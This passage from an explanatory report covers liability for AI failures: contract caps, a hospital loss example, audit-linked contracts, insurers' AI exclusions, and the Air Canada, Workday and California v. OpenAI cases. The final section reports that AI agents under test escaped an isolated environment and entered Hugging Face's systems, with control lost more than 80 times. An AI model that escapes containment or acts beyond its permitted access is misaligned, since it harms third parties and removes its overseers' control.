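Consumers get even less. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of generative AI services as of November 2025. Every provider could change its service without notice, and none gave any assurance of quality.

### What customers sign

Large customers can negotiate, but few change much. Common Paper publishes free contract templates, and its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, including contracts for cloud software, which many AI products resemble. In the year to June 2026, 99% of the cloud contracts capped liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96% set the cap at one times the fees. The terms are this uniform partly because these companies start from templates.

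About 20% of the contracts included a negotiated change specific to AI, up from under 4% in 2024. Some of these changes favour the supplier, such as those making the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of the output. Customers did better on serious misconduct. The share of contracts with no limit on liability for certain claims, typically gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year.

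Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports figures from the contract-rating company TermScout. Only 17% of AI vendors warranted that their product matched its documentation, compared with 42% of cloud software suppliers generally. Among AI vendors, 88% capped their own liability, but only 38% capped the customer's.

### A loss of 5 million euros

Suppose the hospital pays the integrator 200,000 euros a year, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. A faulty update costs the hospital 5 million euros in repeat scans, extra staff, legal fees and settlements with patients. Even if the integrator admits fault, it pays 200,000 euros and the hospital bears the other 4.8 million, or 96% of the loss.

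| Contract term | Integrator pays | Hospital is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | €200,000 | €4.8 million |
| Cap of two years' fees | €400,000 | €4.6 million |
| Cap of five years' fees | €1 million | €4 million |
| No cap for wilful misconduct, and the hospital proves it | €5 million, if it can pay | Nothing |

A cap set at the fees *paid in the previous 12 months* can be even lower. If the hospital pays monthly and the failure comes after three months, the cap is 50,000 euros.

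Evidence matters most in the last row. If the integrator knowingly replaced version 4.2 with a cheaper model, an attestation report or a failed audit that proved the swap was deliberate could be worth 4.8 million euros to the hospital. If the records showed only that the drafts were poor, the hospital would get 200,000 euros. OpenAI's agreement has an exception to its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms do not, although the law in some countries may override the cap.

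The integrator has the same problem with the host. If it pays the host 60,000 euros a year under a similar cap, it can recover at most 60,000 euros for the host's error, however much it owes the patients. Each cap depends on the price of one service, not on the harm that service can cause. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* argues that the customer, which has the least control over the technology, ends up bearing the loss.

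### Paying for proof, and learning of faults later

A hospital is too small a customer to dictate terms to a large provider, but its regulator may be able to help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects providers of AI agents to resist promises about performance, because nobody can predict what unwanted actions an agent might take. Financial regulators overcame similar resistance from outsourcing companies by requiring the firms they supervise to obtain certain terms, including access for auditors and the regulator. Suppliers that wanted those firms as customers then offered special contracts.

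A contract can also link payment to an audit that runs throughout the service, as *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) proposes. The customer can stop at any time, and the provider loses its payment if the evidence against it crosses a threshold.

In a hypothetical version for the scan tool, the score starts at 1. After each scan with a confirmed diagnosis, the hospital multiplies the score by 0.9 if the tool was right and by 1.9 if it was wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, as promised, the expected score stays at 1, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 scans, and the integrator loses the payment.

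With these multipliers, a copy that reads 89% of scans correctly would usually escape, because its score tends to shrink too. The hospital could protect an honest integrator further by raising the threshold, but the contract would then cost more. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* illustrates this trade-off with the published accuracy and costs of two Claude models on 50 coding tasks.

Contracts for testing a model need a clause on faults in the test set-up, since a fault like the one at Irregular may surface months after the customer has relied on the result. Most contracts require the tester to report only incidents in the customer's own test. The opinion column in SC Media proposes that the tester also report a serious defect in any configuration or shared service that the customer's test used, even if the defect is found later, during someone else's test.

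The notice would list the affected runs, when they took place, which control failed and what evidence is missing. This is a modest request that would help small customers most, because leading AI developers can usually get an answer directly from their testers.

### AI exclusions and AI cover

The hospital could insure the 4.8 million euros, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Until recently most policies didn't mention it, so a general policy might cover an AI error by default. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them:

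- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

The third could leave the integrator uninsured for a missed nodule, although the two sides might dispute whether generative AI caused the injury. The tool drafts text, but it also marks nodules, which is closer to classification. Mistakes by the hospital's doctors normally fall under separate malpractice cover. Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

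AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked US state regulators for broader powers to exclude AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. In October John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

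The law firm Jones Day argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies still cover many AI losses, but that customers may lose this cover at their next renewal. Insurers are also selling separate AI policies. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that when a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer may have to argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it.

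Shared models make the risk hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of losing 5 million euros in a year. It expects ten claims a year, or 50,000 euros per hospital. If the failures are independent, it will almost never face more than about 20 claims in a year. If all the hospitals' tools depend on one base model that fails everywhere in one year out of a hundred, the average cost is still 50,000 euros per hospital, but the insurer owes 5 billion euros in the year the model fails.

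Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, said insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company, but they can't price the risk of one widely used model failing and causing thousands of claims at once.

The insurer has to know which customers share a base model to estimate that danger, and many customers don't know. Cursor's customers couldn't have told an insurer that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, because Cursor's announcement left it out. There is also little claims history. If 100 hospitals had each used a tool for a year without a loss, the true yearly loss rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would triple the fair premium to 150,000 euros. An unannounced change of model would make even that history unreliable.

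Missing logs can also cost the insurer money after it has paid the customer. An insurer normally takes over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. That claim may be worth nothing without records of what the host ran, and the 200,000-euro cap may still apply even if the records exist.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him, wrongly, that he could apply for the discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

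Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

Moffatt had the evidence he needed, a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. He didn't have to find out which model wrote it or who supplied the software. An airline trying to recover its loss from a supplier would need much more, including the contract, the logs and some proof that the supplier's product was at fault.

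### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, after employers that used its recruitment platform had rejected more than 100 of his applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He sued the supplier instead of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday might be acting as the employers' agent.

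On 22 June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Workday had argued that California's law shouldn't apply to applicants and jobs outside the state. The judge let the claim proceed at this stage because the applicants allege that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools in California, lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers keep full control of hiring.

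Mobley could see only his own results. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* describes a rejection that arrived at that hour on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. Showing that a tool disadvantages a group requires comparing how often it rejects people inside and outside that group, and Workday and the employers hold those records. The employers' settings also matter, because Workday's defence depends on how much the employers decided for themselves. To win, the applicants will probably need data from both.

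### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face wasn't a party to the test and had no contract with OpenAI that covered such conduct. It therefore had no audit right and no promise of notice, but it also hadn't agreed to a liability cap.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also claims that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

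The state is seeking penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders that would change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total only 200,000 dollars for each of the two named OpenAI organisations, so the surrender of profits and the court orders could matter far more.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own systems, but OpenAI holds most of the remaining evidence. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. The complaint alleges that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency (Associated Press'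 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

OpenAI replies that every major AI developer has the same problem. It says it has published detailed reports and will keep sharing information with the state. The attorney general could demand records with a subpoena before suing, which a private victim usually can't do. A smaller organisation that hadn't noticed agents entering its systems wouldn't know it had anyone to sue.
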